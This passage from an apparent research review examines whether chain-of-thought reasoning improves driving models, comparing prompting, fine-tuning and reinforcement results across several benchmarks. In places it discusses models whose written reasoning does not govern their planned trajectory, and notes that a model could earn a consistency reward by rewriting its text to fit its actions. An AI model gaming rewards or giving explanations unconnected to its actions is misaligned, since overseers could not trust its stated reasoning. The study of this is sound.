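| Risk | The car reaches the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds; swerving left risks a head-on collision | The model miscalculates the time |
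| Manoeuvre | Emergency braking | The model steers left despite a correct analysis |

A model that answers directly can make the same mistakes, but a model that writes out its steps then uses those mistakes as input for the next step. If it leaves the oncoming car off its list, steering left looks as safe as braking. If each of the four steps is right 95% of the time and the model never recovers from a mistake, it gets all four right only about 81% of the time.

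### The same model with and without the instruction

Early results were encouraging. In *PKRD-CoT*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 real driving scenes, asking it whether to speed up, slow down, stop, keep its speed or change lane. It chose correctly in 72% of scenes with a plain request and in 88% when the prompt told it to act as the driver of a self-driving car. A prompt that also set out steps for observation, identification, memory and decision raised this to 94%. Giving the model a role therefore added 16 correct scenes, and the steps added six. In the paper's printed example, the plainer prompts led GPT-4 to stop and the structured one led it to keep its speed, which Luo and colleagues considered more appropriate, though a different judge might have preferred the cautious answer.

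Later researchers used larger tests. Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, built DriveQA, a benchmark whose text part has 26,000 multiple-choice questions based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC. Corbière, Roburin and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVINGVQA*, collected 3,931 questions from practice sites for the French driving-theory exam, keeping only those that require the picture, and held back 789 for testing. As in the real exam, the model must select every correct option to get the mark.

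Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Temporal Gap*, tested a more basic ability by showing models short clips from the CARLA simulator and asking whether the car was going forward or backward, turning left or right, or speeding up or slowing down. They compared two prompts, both of which included one labelled example of each answer. The step-by-step prompt also explained how to work out the car's motion from a stationary object. For instance, if the object grows larger, the car is moving towards it.

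The table gives the percentage of correct answers in these three tests. For the clips, it covers two of the five models that received both prompts.

| Test | Model | Direct | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveQA, text | Gemma-2 2B | 44.2 | 52.8 | +8.6 |
| | Gemma-2 9B | 71.0 | 72.2 | +1.2 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 55.9 | 56.2 | +0.3 |
| | Llama-3.2 3B | 50.9 | 48.9 | −2.0 |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 69.8 | 71.1 | +1.4 |
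| DrivingVQA | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 29.0 | 28.8 | −0.2 |
| | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 33.5 | 32.6 | −0.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |
| Clips: forward/backward | Qwen3-VL | 50.3 | 54.0 | +3.8 |
| | InternVL 3.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Clips: left/right | Qwen3-VL | 72.6 | 60.8 | −11.8 |
| | InternVL 3.5 | 70.1 | 56.8 | −13.3 |
| Clips: faster/slower | Qwen3-VL | 77.1 | 68.8 | −8.3 |
| | InternVL 3.5 | 53.0 | 56.3 | +3.3 |

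GPT-4o's gain on DrivingVQA is about 13 questions, which could be due to chance. On DriveQA, only the smallest model improved by much overall, but the effect was larger on questions about right of way and lane selection. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1 8B's score on these questions from 48.2% to 65.9%, and three of the other four models gained between 4 and 7 points. These questions require the model to combine several facts, such as who arrived first and who is turning, so in theory they should benefit most from reasoning.

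The clips show the opposite effect. InternVL 3.5 recognised 41% of left turns with the plain prompt but only 14% with the step-by-step one, while it labelled almost every right turn correctly with both. The reasoning strengthened its existing preference for "right". Qwen2.5-VL changed its answers, but its average stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. It answered "accelerating" almost every time with the plain prompt. With the step-by-step prompt, it recognised 62% of the decelerating clips but only 39% of the accelerating ones.

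Sreeram and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 320 clips for each pair of motions, after which most scored between 96% and 100% on held-out clips. They caution that the fine-tuned models may have relied on visual cues in single frames rather than motion, since they ran no test with the frames shuffled. Even so, the videos contained the information needed to tell the answers apart, and the written instructions did not get the models to use it.

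Step-by-step prompts can also lower accuracy on images unrelated to driving. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that they did so for both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 on all three visual datasets tested, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. Kancheti and colleagues also found losses on spatial questions.

### Finding the right objects

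DrivingVQA also gives some evidence about which step goes wrong. Corbière and colleagues define visual chain of thought as finding the relevant objects, identifying their attributes, working out their relative positions, and reasoning about what to do. In every picture, human annotators marked the relevant objects, such as a car in the rear-view mirror with its indicator on.

The researchers then fine-tuned several versions of LLaVA-OneVision 7B. After training, reasoning scored slightly higher than answering directly for the first time, at 55.5% against 53.7%, although the reasoning version's scores varied by nearly 2 points between training runs. The model scored 58.7% when it also received the names of the relevant objects, and 60.4% when it received close-up crops of them. A version that had to find the objects itself before looking at the crops scored 57.5%. Help with identifying the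 relevant objects therefore raised the score more than reasoning did, at least for this model. Adding the objects' coordinates to their names made almost no difference.

Six people averaged 71.7% on a sample of the questions. The questions are still difficult for newer small models. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 45.5% and 55.8% for five models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo scored lowest. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 53.8% in this set-up without any further training, 20 points more than Corbière and colleagues measured.

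### Adding information to the prompt

Many step-by-step prompts give the model extra information as well as telling it to reason. They may name the type of danger, quote the law or describe what other drivers did, and any of these could improve the answer on its own.

In *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) studied two such additions on real near misses. They used 1,000 dashcam videos from a Japanese collection, divided evenly among seven types of risk, such as a conflict with a pedestrian or a merging vehicle. Software captioned each video, and the researchers checked the captions by hand. Language models then read the caption and chose one of eight evasive manoeuvres: the four in the example above plus combinations such as braking while steering left. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the human driver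 had done to avoid the accident.

Every prompt in the study told the model to reason step by step, first describing the road context, then the other car's position and action, and finally choosing a manoeuvre and justifying it. Because the study had no direct prompt for comparison, its results only measure the effect of additions to the step-by-step prompt.

The first addition was the type of risk, which Gan and colleagues call risk-aware prompting. Five models received it.

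| Model | Caption only | Caption and risk type |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 89.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7% | 94.1% |

The average gain is 0.9 points. The people who checked the captions also checked the risk types, so this is the gain from correct labels. A car would have to identify the type of risk itself, and a wrong label could mislead the model.

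The second addition was a set of similar past cases. Gan and colleagues kept 900 of the videos as a case base and tested on the other 100. For each test video, the program looked up cases with the same type of risk and the most similar captions, and added them to the prompt along with the human driver's manoeuvre and the reason for it. As a control, other prompts contained randomly chosen cases. This control separates the effect of relevant cases from the effect of seeing any worked example.

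Qwen2.5 scored 87% with either no cases or five random ones, and 90% with five similar ones. A single random case often lowered a model's score. Phi-4 fell from 88% to 78% with one random case, but rose to 91% with five similar ones. With only 100 test videos, a gain of 3 points means three more correct answers, so the evidence that a random case does harm is stronger than the evidence that similar cases help. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length without being prompted to, did worse as more cases were added, whether they were similar or random.

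Retrieval had a clearer effect on DriveQA. Wei and colleagues added relevant passages from the driver's handbooks to the step-by-step prompt, and all five models improved, by 3.9 to 15.3 points. The average gain was 6.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the instruction to reason. Some gain was expected because the test was drawn from the same handbooks, but the result shows that the models struggled mainly because they didn't know the rules. DiLu's gains from a memory of past situations support the same conclusion.

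Step-by-step reasoning sometimes helps only when the prompt also gives the model guidance. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-4.1 on a scene in which the car has been stuck behind a cyclist for 24 seconds. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid lines prohibit overtaking. Most experts the team had interviewed earlier would overtake anyway. Without further guidance, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs, with or without step-by-step instructions.

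The researchers then added to the prompt 13 considerations that the experts had mentioned, including safety, legality, efficiency and the comfort of others. With these, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs when it answered without prescribed reasoning and in all 30 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest version, went from 0 runs without prescribed reasoning to 8 with step-by-step reasoning. The instruction to reason had a large effect here, but it worked by making the models apply the considerations they had been given. Whether overtaking across a double solid line is the better decision is a value judgement.

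### Taking a vote

The cyclist experiment also shows that a prompted decision can change with the permitted length of the explanation, even when the scene and the model stay the same. When Suryana and colleagues let GPT-4.1 write step-by-step explanations of any length, it overtook in 50% of runs. When they asked for a few sentences, it overtook in 97%. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away and a prompt that made it compare both options, the model overtook in 93% of runs with unlimited explanations and in none with short ones.

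A common remedy for variation between runs is self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and the most frequent answer is chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that a vote over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's older PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

For two possible answers and independent runs, the effect is easy to calculate. If each run is right with probability $p$, a majority of three is right with probability

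$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$ this gives 0.78, but with $p = 0.4$ it gives 0.35. Voting improves decisions that the model usually gets right and makes the others worse. In mathematics, the right answer can win even when most runs are wrong, because wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers. A driving model that chooses between braking and steering has few possible wrong answers, so its wrong runs are more likely to agree. The runs are also not independent, because if a caption leaves out the oncoming car, every run will reason without it.

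There is little evidence on voting in driving. In a simulator trial, Suryana and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 twice and, if the answers differed, a third time, which amounts to a majority of three. *LUNA-AD* (2026) describes a system that weights each vote by the model's stated confidence. If the model recommends braking in two runs, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and steering in a third, with 0.9, braking wins with 1.1 out of 2.0. The weighting helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *X-Blocks* (2026) instead uses voting to classify explanations that people have written about driving.

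### Errors planted in the reasoning

Another way to study reliability is to put a mistake into a chain of reasoning and see whether the model corrects it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models this way on school mathematics problems, not driving. Each model received the first steps of a solution, either correct or altered, and was asked to finish it. The test used 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

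A false calculation lowered average accuracy the most, from 96.4% to 78.4%. Changing units partway through, such as from minutes to seconds, lowered it by 8.6 points, although some of those answers were arguably right because the question did not specify a unit. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points with a false claim attributed to the problem's author, 2.2 points with missing steps, and 0.4 points with irrelevant extra steps.

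The effect of a false calculation depended strongly on the model. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not fall. In one problem, the altered solution contained the false sum 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and gave the wrong answer. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, recalculated and finished correctly.

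A similar error in the pedestrian scene would be a wrong distance in the first step. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can check a sum from the text alone but must look at the image again to check a distance. Zhang's experiment with swapped images suggests that small open models fail at this second kind of check, while frontier models succeed. Small models are cheaper and faster to run in a car, but they are also the most likely to carry their first mistake through to the manoeuvre.

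### From answers to driving

Most of these experiments score a quiz answer or a chosen manoeuvre. An answer such as "emergency braking" doesn't specify how hard to brake or when to stop braking. A match with the human driver doesn't show that the manoeuvre would have worked, or that a different one would have failed. Gan and colleagues balanced their videos by type of risk but not by manoeuvre, so if most of the drivers braked, a model that always recommended braking would score well.

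General-purpose models are much weaker at drawing a path than at naming a manoeuvre. Wei and colleagues used OpenEMMA, an open framework for getting waypoints from such models, to obtain trajectories on nuScenes. LLaVA-1.6 missed the recorded path by an average of 2.98 metres and InternVL-2.5 by 3.06. AD-MLP, which has no camera input, had an error below 1 metre. Training the two models on DriveQA's questions improved their knowledge of the rules but reduced their errors only slightly, to 2.91 and 2.71 metres. The KITScenes study also collected trajectories from prompted general-purpose models.

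Comparisons of direct and step-by-step prompts have also become harder to interpret since 2023. Models then usually needed an instruction or examples to reason at length, but many now do so by default. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people and models on driving videos from Lima and New York, added a block of reasoning questions for this reason. If a model reasons by default, a small difference between the two prompts may mean only that it reasoned both times, the problem that Ariel and colleagues raised about older comparisons. Most of the models in the comparisons above date from 2024 or 2025, and many are small, so the results are weak evidence of how much a frontier model of late 2026 gains from reasoning about a hazard.

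## Models trained with and without reasoning text

Prompting experiments can't show whether a model could learn to drive better by reasoning. The most direct test is to train two copies of one model on the same scenes, one with reasoning text before each trajectory and one with trajectories alone. Two studies designed to make this comparison found almost no difference. Nvidia made a similar comparison for its Alpamayo-R1 model and found that reasoning text helped a little in ordinary driving and more in difficult scenes. Fine-tuning had a far larger effect than reasoning text.

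### Ordinary city driving

Song and colleagues built a dataset called DriveMind for this purpose, with about 50,000 samples from nuPlan covering 61 types of situation. About a third are hard, such as turns, lane changes and crossings with pedestrians, and about a quarter are simple, such as waiting in traffic. Each sample has images from eight cameras at a single moment, along with text giving the car's speed, its positions over the last three seconds and a point on the next stretch of its route. The target output is reasoning text followed by the car's positions and velocities over the next three seconds.

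GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning text from the images, the dataset's labels for objects, lanes and traffic lights, and the driver's future path. Its instructions were to sound predictive and not to reveal that it had been given the future path. People reviewed about 5,000 of the texts and sent back only two. A typical text covers the lanes, lights, signs, weather and nearby road users, then ends with a driving decision.

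Song and colleagues could remove any of these elements and retrain the model. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and repeated two of the runs with an older model, LLaVA-1.6. They tested each version on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types. nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and resembles the NAVSIM score, but it also penalises speeding and driving against traffic, and it falls to zero if the car barely moves. Here too, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

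| Model | Images | Reasoning text | Motion and route inputs | Closed-loop score at 3 s | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Yes | Yes | All | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Qwen | Yes | No | All | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| Qwen | No | No | All | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Qwen | Yes | Yes | No past positions | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Qwen | Yes | Yes | Route only | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Qwen | Yes | Yes | None | 79.19 | 6.58% |
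| LLaVA | Yes | Yes | All | 91.32 | 3.05% |
| LLaVA | No | No | All | 92.87 | 2.09% |

Neither reasoning text nor images made a meaningful difference to the score, but removing the ego history and route lowered it by 13 points. Collision rates differed a little more. With Qwen, the version that reasoned had slightly fewer collisions than the version that didn't, but with LLaVA, it had more than the version without reasoning or images. Over 2,800 scenarios, the gap between 2.15% and 2.55% is about 11 collisions, which could easily be due to chance.

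Some of the 13-point loss was unavoidable. The images show a single moment, so a model that doesn't receive the car's speed can't reliably predict how far the car will travel in three seconds. The experiments also didn't include a version of Qwen with neither reasoning text nor motion and route inputs, so they don't show whether reasoning helps when the car's recent motion is unavailable, which is where it has the most room to help.

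The high score of the model without images is another reason to doubt the test. Its text input doesn't mention traffic lights or pedestrians, yet in scenes where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, it scored 95.06, against 95.27 for the model with images and reasoning. It could do well there by continuing to wait. It also scored about the same as the full model in the hard scenes, with 88.84 against 88.56. Longer tests are harder to do well on without images. In the Bench2Drive results listed in *CoT4AD* (Wang, Yu and Tang, 2025), AD-MLP, the small network without cameras that did so well on nuScenes, completed none of the routes successfully. Song and colleagues themselves attribute the high scores to the benchmark, since recent motion predicts the human path well and little in the scene changes during the test.

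### What the trained models rely on

A model trained with reasoning text could use that text and still score the same as one trained without it, if gains in some scenes offset losses in others. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that comparing separately trained models can't determine whether one model's trajectory depends on what its own text says. This is true of the comparisons in the table, but Song and colleagues also tested a single trained model. They let it write its reasoning, replaced the final driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and had the model generate the trajectory from there. Its closed-loop score was 92.17, almost the same as without the replacement.

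This is stronger evidence that the stated decision had little influence on the plan. But the rest of the text stayed in place, so the model may still have used the descriptions of lights and vehicles. The images also had little influence. Swapping them for a contradictory scene left the score at 92.27, and cropping them and adding noise lowered it to 90.79.

Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on each earlier one, in the model after reinforcement fine-tuning. The table shows where the model's attention went while it generated the trajectory. Attention not listed in the table went to other text.

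| Source | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Motion and route inputs | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Reasoning text | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

When the same model wrote its reasoning, the share of attention going to the images rose from 2.9% in the early layers to 11.5% in the final one. The images therefore received more attention during reasoning than during planning. These figures only weakly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The reasoning text received about a fifth of the attention, more than the motion and route inputs did in the early and middle layers. Attention also doesn't show whether the information changed the output, so the swapped decision is better evidence.

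Another test gave the model a false velocity. Song and colleagues added a sideways component to the speed in the text input, equal to a fraction $\delta$ of the car's actual speed $v$, and left the images alone. They compared the end of the new trajectory, $\tilde p$, with the end of the original one, $p$:

$$\text{RID} = \text{mean}\left(\frac{\lVert p - \tilde p \rVert}{\delta\, v\, T}\right).$$

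$T$ is the length of the plan, three seconds. The denominator is how far the car would drift if it kept the false sideways velocity for the whole plan. A relative intervention degree (RID) of 0 means the error did not move the model's planned path, and 1 means the path moved by the full drift distance.

| $\delta$ | Average shift at the end of the path | RID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
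| 0.06 | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 0.10 | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 0.30 | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At 11 metres per second, a $\delta$ of 0.1 adds 1.1 metres per second sideways, or 3.3 metres over the whole plan. With an RID of 2.17, the path would shift by about 7 metres, roughly two lanes. In one example, the reasoning text correctly had the car wait at a red light with pedestrians nearby, but the planned trajectory swerved to the side. When the researchers instead mirrored the sideways part of the past positions, the planned manoeuvre changed direction and contradicted the reasoning in every sample they checked.

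Cars rarely slide sideways at a tenth of their speed, so these inputs are unusual, and a planner has good reason to rely on its speedometer. The amplification is harder to justify, because a model that followed the false reading exactly would have an RID of 1, and one that checked it against the cameras would have a lower RID.

GPT-4o, which the study didn't fine-tune for driving, had the same problem to a lesser degree. With $\delta$ at 0.1, its paths shifted by 2.55 metres (an RID of 1.35), even when it correctly wrote that the car was moving straight in its lane. So training on recordings can't be the only reason models follow the text input over the scene, though it may make the problem worse. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the test doesn't show how the frontier models of late 2026 would respond.

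### Rare and difficult scenes

Reasoning may add little in ordinary traffic, where continuing the car's motion is usually right. In *CORAL*, a Princeton senior thesis, Shi (2026) compared training with and without reasoning text on Waymo's end-to-end dataset, which consists of rare events. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B both ways under identical conditions, then applied GRPO to both versions with the Rater Feedback Score as the reward. On the test set, the version with reasoning scored 7.96 and the version without it scored 7.97.

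The version with reasoning learned faster and reached a lower training loss. This doesn't necessarily mean it learned more about driving, because the two losses cover different text. Explanations contain many predictable words, which can lower the average loss per token without improving the waypoints. Both versions did well in simple scenes. Their errors were concentrated in sharp bends and scenes with a lot of interaction between road users, where reasoning should have been most useful.

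The best evidence that reasoning text helps comes from Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The paper criticises existing reasoning data because many explanations are vague ("be cautious"), mention facts that don't affect the decision, such as sunny weather, or refer to events after the moment of decision. Nvidia's dataset, Chain of Causation, has a stricter format. For each video, the labelling process finds a moment about half a second before the driver changes behaviour. The two seconds before this moment supply the possible causes, and the six seconds after it show what the driver did. The decision must come from a fixed list of 7 options for speed, such as yielding, and 8 for direction, such as briefly crossing the lane line to get round an obstacle. The explanation links the decision only to the causes that mattered. For the delivery truck, it might read "Nudge left out of the lane because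 a stopped truck blocks it and the oncoming car is far away."

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. People labelled some of them, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. When Nvidia had GPT-5 grade explanations with true-or-false questions, the structured ones scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than the free-form ones. GPT-5 had also labelled some of the data in the structured format, although its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

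The model itself has two parts. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason reads two front cameras and the ego history, then writes the reasoning. A smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into a trajectory by flow matching. It starts from random noise $a_0$ and refines it in small steps:

$$a_{t+\delta_t} = a_t + \delta_t\, v(a_t, o, \text{reasoning}).$$

Here $a$ is a list of 64 accelerations and curvatures, one for each tenth of a second, $o$ is the camera and motion input, and $v$ is the direction of change the network has learned. The reasoning can shape the trajectory at every step, though the network can also learn to rely on $o$ alone.

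Nvidia measured the effect of the reasoning text by fine-tuning an already trained driving model on the Chain of Causation scenes in three ways: with trajectories alone, with short action labels such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and with full explanations. The table gives the error in metres over about six seconds. Each model produced six trajectories per scene, and only the one closest to the human path counted.

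| Scenes | Parameters | Trajectories alone | With action labels | With explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | −1.6% |
| Ordinary, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | −7.0% |
| Ordinary, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | −4.8% |
| Difficult, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | −12.7% |

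Explanations lowered the error in all four comparisons, and most in the difficult scenes. Action labels alone produced about half of the gain in those scenes, so naming the manoeuvre accounts for much of the benefit. The scoring may also favour reasoning because it counts only the best of six trajectories, although a car can follow only one. If the model writes a different explanation each time, its trajectories may spread out more, making it more likely that one lands near the human path.

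Nvidia also compared the models in closed loop, in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% (±2) of scenarios, down from 17% (±3), which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2). Nvidia describes this as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one scenario. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but the distances were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres, when only encounters that were the car's own fault were counted. Nvidia also drove the model on city streets, but did not test a version without reasoning there for comparison.

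### Training the trajectory to follow the text

A different training procedure might keep models from learning to ignore their reasoning. Song and colleagues tried training in two stages. They first taught the model to write reasoning, then trained the planner on the text the model had produced instead of on reference explanations. The closed-loop score was 91.45, slightly lower than before, and it dropped to 74.62 without the motion and route inputs.

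They also applied GRPO to the model that had learned to reason, using 1,000 new samples. The rewards were for positions and velocities close to the recorded ones and for the correct output format, not for the content of the reasoning. The score fell from 92.38 to 91.74. A further version added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered. The model learned to mention more than 70% of them on average, but its trajectory remained almost as dependent on the velocity input. A false sideways velocity of 10% shifted its path by 5.77 metres, compared with 5.89 without the extra reward.

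Nvidia found a similar problem when it applied reinforcement fine-tuning to a small version of Alpamayo-R1. For the first reward, a large reasoning model graded the reasoning text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. For the second, a consistency reward, a program converted the trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and gave a score of 1 if they matched the behaviour described in the text and 0 otherwise. A third reward penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path.

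| Training | Average error | Reasoning grade | Text and trajectory agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning text and the trajectory disagreed in more than a third of cases. Rewarding only the reasoning made the explanations much better, but the text and trajectory agreed less often, and the trajectories moved slightly further from the human path. The average error improved only once the consistency reward was added, and close encounters fell most with the safety reward.

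This result is more hopeful than DriveMind's because it shows that training can make the text and trajectory agree. But a model can earn the consistency reward by changing its text to fit a trajectory it would have chosen anyway, so agreement doesn't prove that the reasoning controls the car. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a model that received the same reinforcement training but didn't use reasoning. Shi did make that comparison, though without a consistency reward, and found no difference.

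### Reasoning in some scenes, and without words

Training a model on reasoning for every scene can make it worse. *Drive-R1* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained several versions of InternVL2-4B and tested them on 799 nuScenes samples. Some versions were first trained on 3 million questions and answers about driving.

| Training | Average L2 error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories alone | 0.59 m | 0.22% |
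| The same model, tested without images | 0.56 m | 0.18% |
| Driving questions, then trajectories alone | 0.45 m | 0.16% |
| Driving questions, then reasoning in every example | 0.56 m | 0.27% |
| Driving questions, then reasoning in half the examples | 0.41 m | 0.11% |
| The same mixture, then reinforcement fine-tuning | 0.37 m | 0.10% |

Li and colleagues call the examples without reasoning "short" chains of thought, which can make it seem that every version reasoned. Including reasoning in all the training examples raised the error from 0.45 to 0.56 metres, while including it in half of them lowered the error to 0.41. They suggest that a small model makes mistakes in long explanations, and that a vague or slightly wrong sentence does more damage to a list of coordinates than to another sentence. They also argue that long reasoning adds noise in simple scenes. AutoVLA and AdaThinkDrive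 develop this idea by having the model choose when to reason.

The gain from the mixture is uncertain. The mixture contained 2,036 examples of each kind, so the model trained on it may have seen twice as many examples as the versions trained on one kind. The paper is also inconsistent, saying that complex scenes received long reasoning but describing a procedure that assigns it to scenes where a plain model already planned well. The collision rates depend on only a few plans out of 799. The first model also did better without images, which suggests that the shortcut that works on other nuScenes tests works on this one too.

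Wang and colleagues trained a model, CoT4AD, on intermediate steps and tested it with and without carrying out those steps while driving. The model learns to recognise objects and lanes, answer questions about the scene, predict future camera images and then plan a path. On Bench2Drive, it reached a driving score of 80.24 when it planned the path directly and 81.22 when it carried out the intermediate steps first. The success rates were 55.22% and 55.78%, a difference of about one route in 220.

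Training on the steps mattered much more, even when the model skipped them while driving. A version trained on none of them had a driving score of 59.89. Adding only the questions and answers raised it to 64.38, only perception to 66.44, and only future images to 72.38. Adding all three raised it to 80.24. This supports the theory that intermediate tasks can improve a network's internal representation of the scene even if the network doesn't write anything down. The questions and answers helped least on their own, although Wang and colleagues didn't test a version trained on just the other two tasks.

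*Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Tan, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model that reasons by predicting the future instead of writing text. The model proposes one second of movement, predicts where nearby road users will be relative to the car, proposes the next second, and so on. It does this for two possible plans before choosing a final path. The predictions are lists of numbers inside the network, and the proposals use the same tokens as the final trajectory. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, report that it produced better trajectories than a model that reasoned in text and one that didn't reason. Predicting the future may help because it is closer to planning than a verbal description is. Part of the advantage may come from the training data, because the model also learns from the recorded future positions of other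 road users.

### Why the results differ

The length of the planned path explains part of the disagreement, because the ego history is less useful for predicting the later seconds. In DriveMind, the average error at three seconds was 0.33 metres with or without reasoning. Alpamayo-R1 also receives the ego history, and Nvidia found that explanations lowered its error in difficult scenes by 12.7% over six seconds but by only 8% over the first three. The gain was also smaller over three seconds in each of the other comparisons.

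The reasoning data also differ in quality. DriveMind's texts list only objects within 20 metres of the car. A car travelling at 11 metres per second covers 33 metres in three seconds, so the list would omit a truck 30 metres ahead that the car could hit within the planned path. The texts also include many details irrelevant to the decision. The printed example describes a pickup truck behind the car and a pedestrian far away, then justifies a gentle left turn partly by the car's own recent changes in velocity. A model can gain little from text that repeats the ego history. Chain of Causation leaves out irrelevant facts, so its explanations may be more useful for planning.

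The difficulty of the scenes also matters, but it can't explain everything, since Shi found no benefit from reasoning on rare events. One possible reason is that the Rater Feedback Score allows an error of a metre or more in any direction at normal city speeds. In Nvidia's tests, explanations reduced the average error by at most 13 centimetres, which would rarely change this score. Shi's result is good evidence that reasoning didn't lead to clearly better manoeuvres, but it doesn't rule out small improvements in the path. The reinforcement fine-tuning of Shi's model before the final test may also have removed an earlier difference.

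The choice of baseline can make the same result look larger or smaller. Nvidia reports that its small model without route information improved by 4.1% over the same model before any training on the Chain of Causation scenes. The improvement is only 1.6% over a model fine-tuned on the same scenes without explanations. Similarly, reasoning in Drive-R1 looks harmful when it accompanies every example but helpful when it accompanies half of them.

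The researchers also had different aims. Nvidia was developing a product line and tested it mainly on its own internal data, which makes the result hard for others to check. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues were also presenting new systems. Song and colleagues set out to test whether reasoning and planning were disconnected, and they sometimes read ambiguous evidence, such as the attention measurements, as support for a disconnect. Shi had no system to promote but used only one small model. No outside group has repeated Nvidia's comparison with data of the same quality and a neutral set of difficult scenes.

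### The larger effect of fine-tuning

Other training choices usually matter more than reasoning text. In Drive-R1, training on 3 million questions about driving lowered the error from 0.59 to 0.45 metres, while adding reasoning to half the later examples lowered it by a further 0.04 metres. In Nvidia's tests, increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments reduced the error by 14%, and increasing the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced it by 11%. Both reductions are larger than the one from reasoning text in ordinary scenes. Producing the trajectory by flow matching instead of token by token raised the distance between at-fault events in the simulator from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, while reasoning text hardly changed that distance.

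DriveMind shows the largest contrast between the effect of fine-tuning and the effect of adding reasoning text. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a closed-loop score of 36.99, and its paths deviated from the human ones by an average of 7 metres over three seconds. Fine-tuning on trajectories alone raised the score to 92.60. Including reasoning text in the training data lowered it by 0.22 points.

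A small amount of training produced most of this gain. When Song and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to the original model, training on 1,000 samples raised its score to 84.51. Without the motion and route inputs, the same procedure reached only 55.44, and the car collided in 20% of cases. Song and colleagues describe this last model as worse than the original. Its collision rate and open-loop score were worse, but its closed-loop score was not.

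The version that never saw an image also improved by 55 points, so most of the gain in this test probably came from learning to continue the car's recent motion along its route and to write the result in the required format, rather than from learning to understand traffic.

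## Reinforcement fine-tuning and training on failures

A model trained only on recordings of careful drivers gets no examples of crashes. In the truck scene, supervised fine-tuning gives it one good path to copy. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a simulator scores the model's own plans, so the model also learns which plans to avoid. Reinforcement fine-tuning has raised benchmark scores in almost every study since 2025, but it has reduced collisions less consistently. Much of the gain does not depend on reasoning text.

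### Where the higher scores come from

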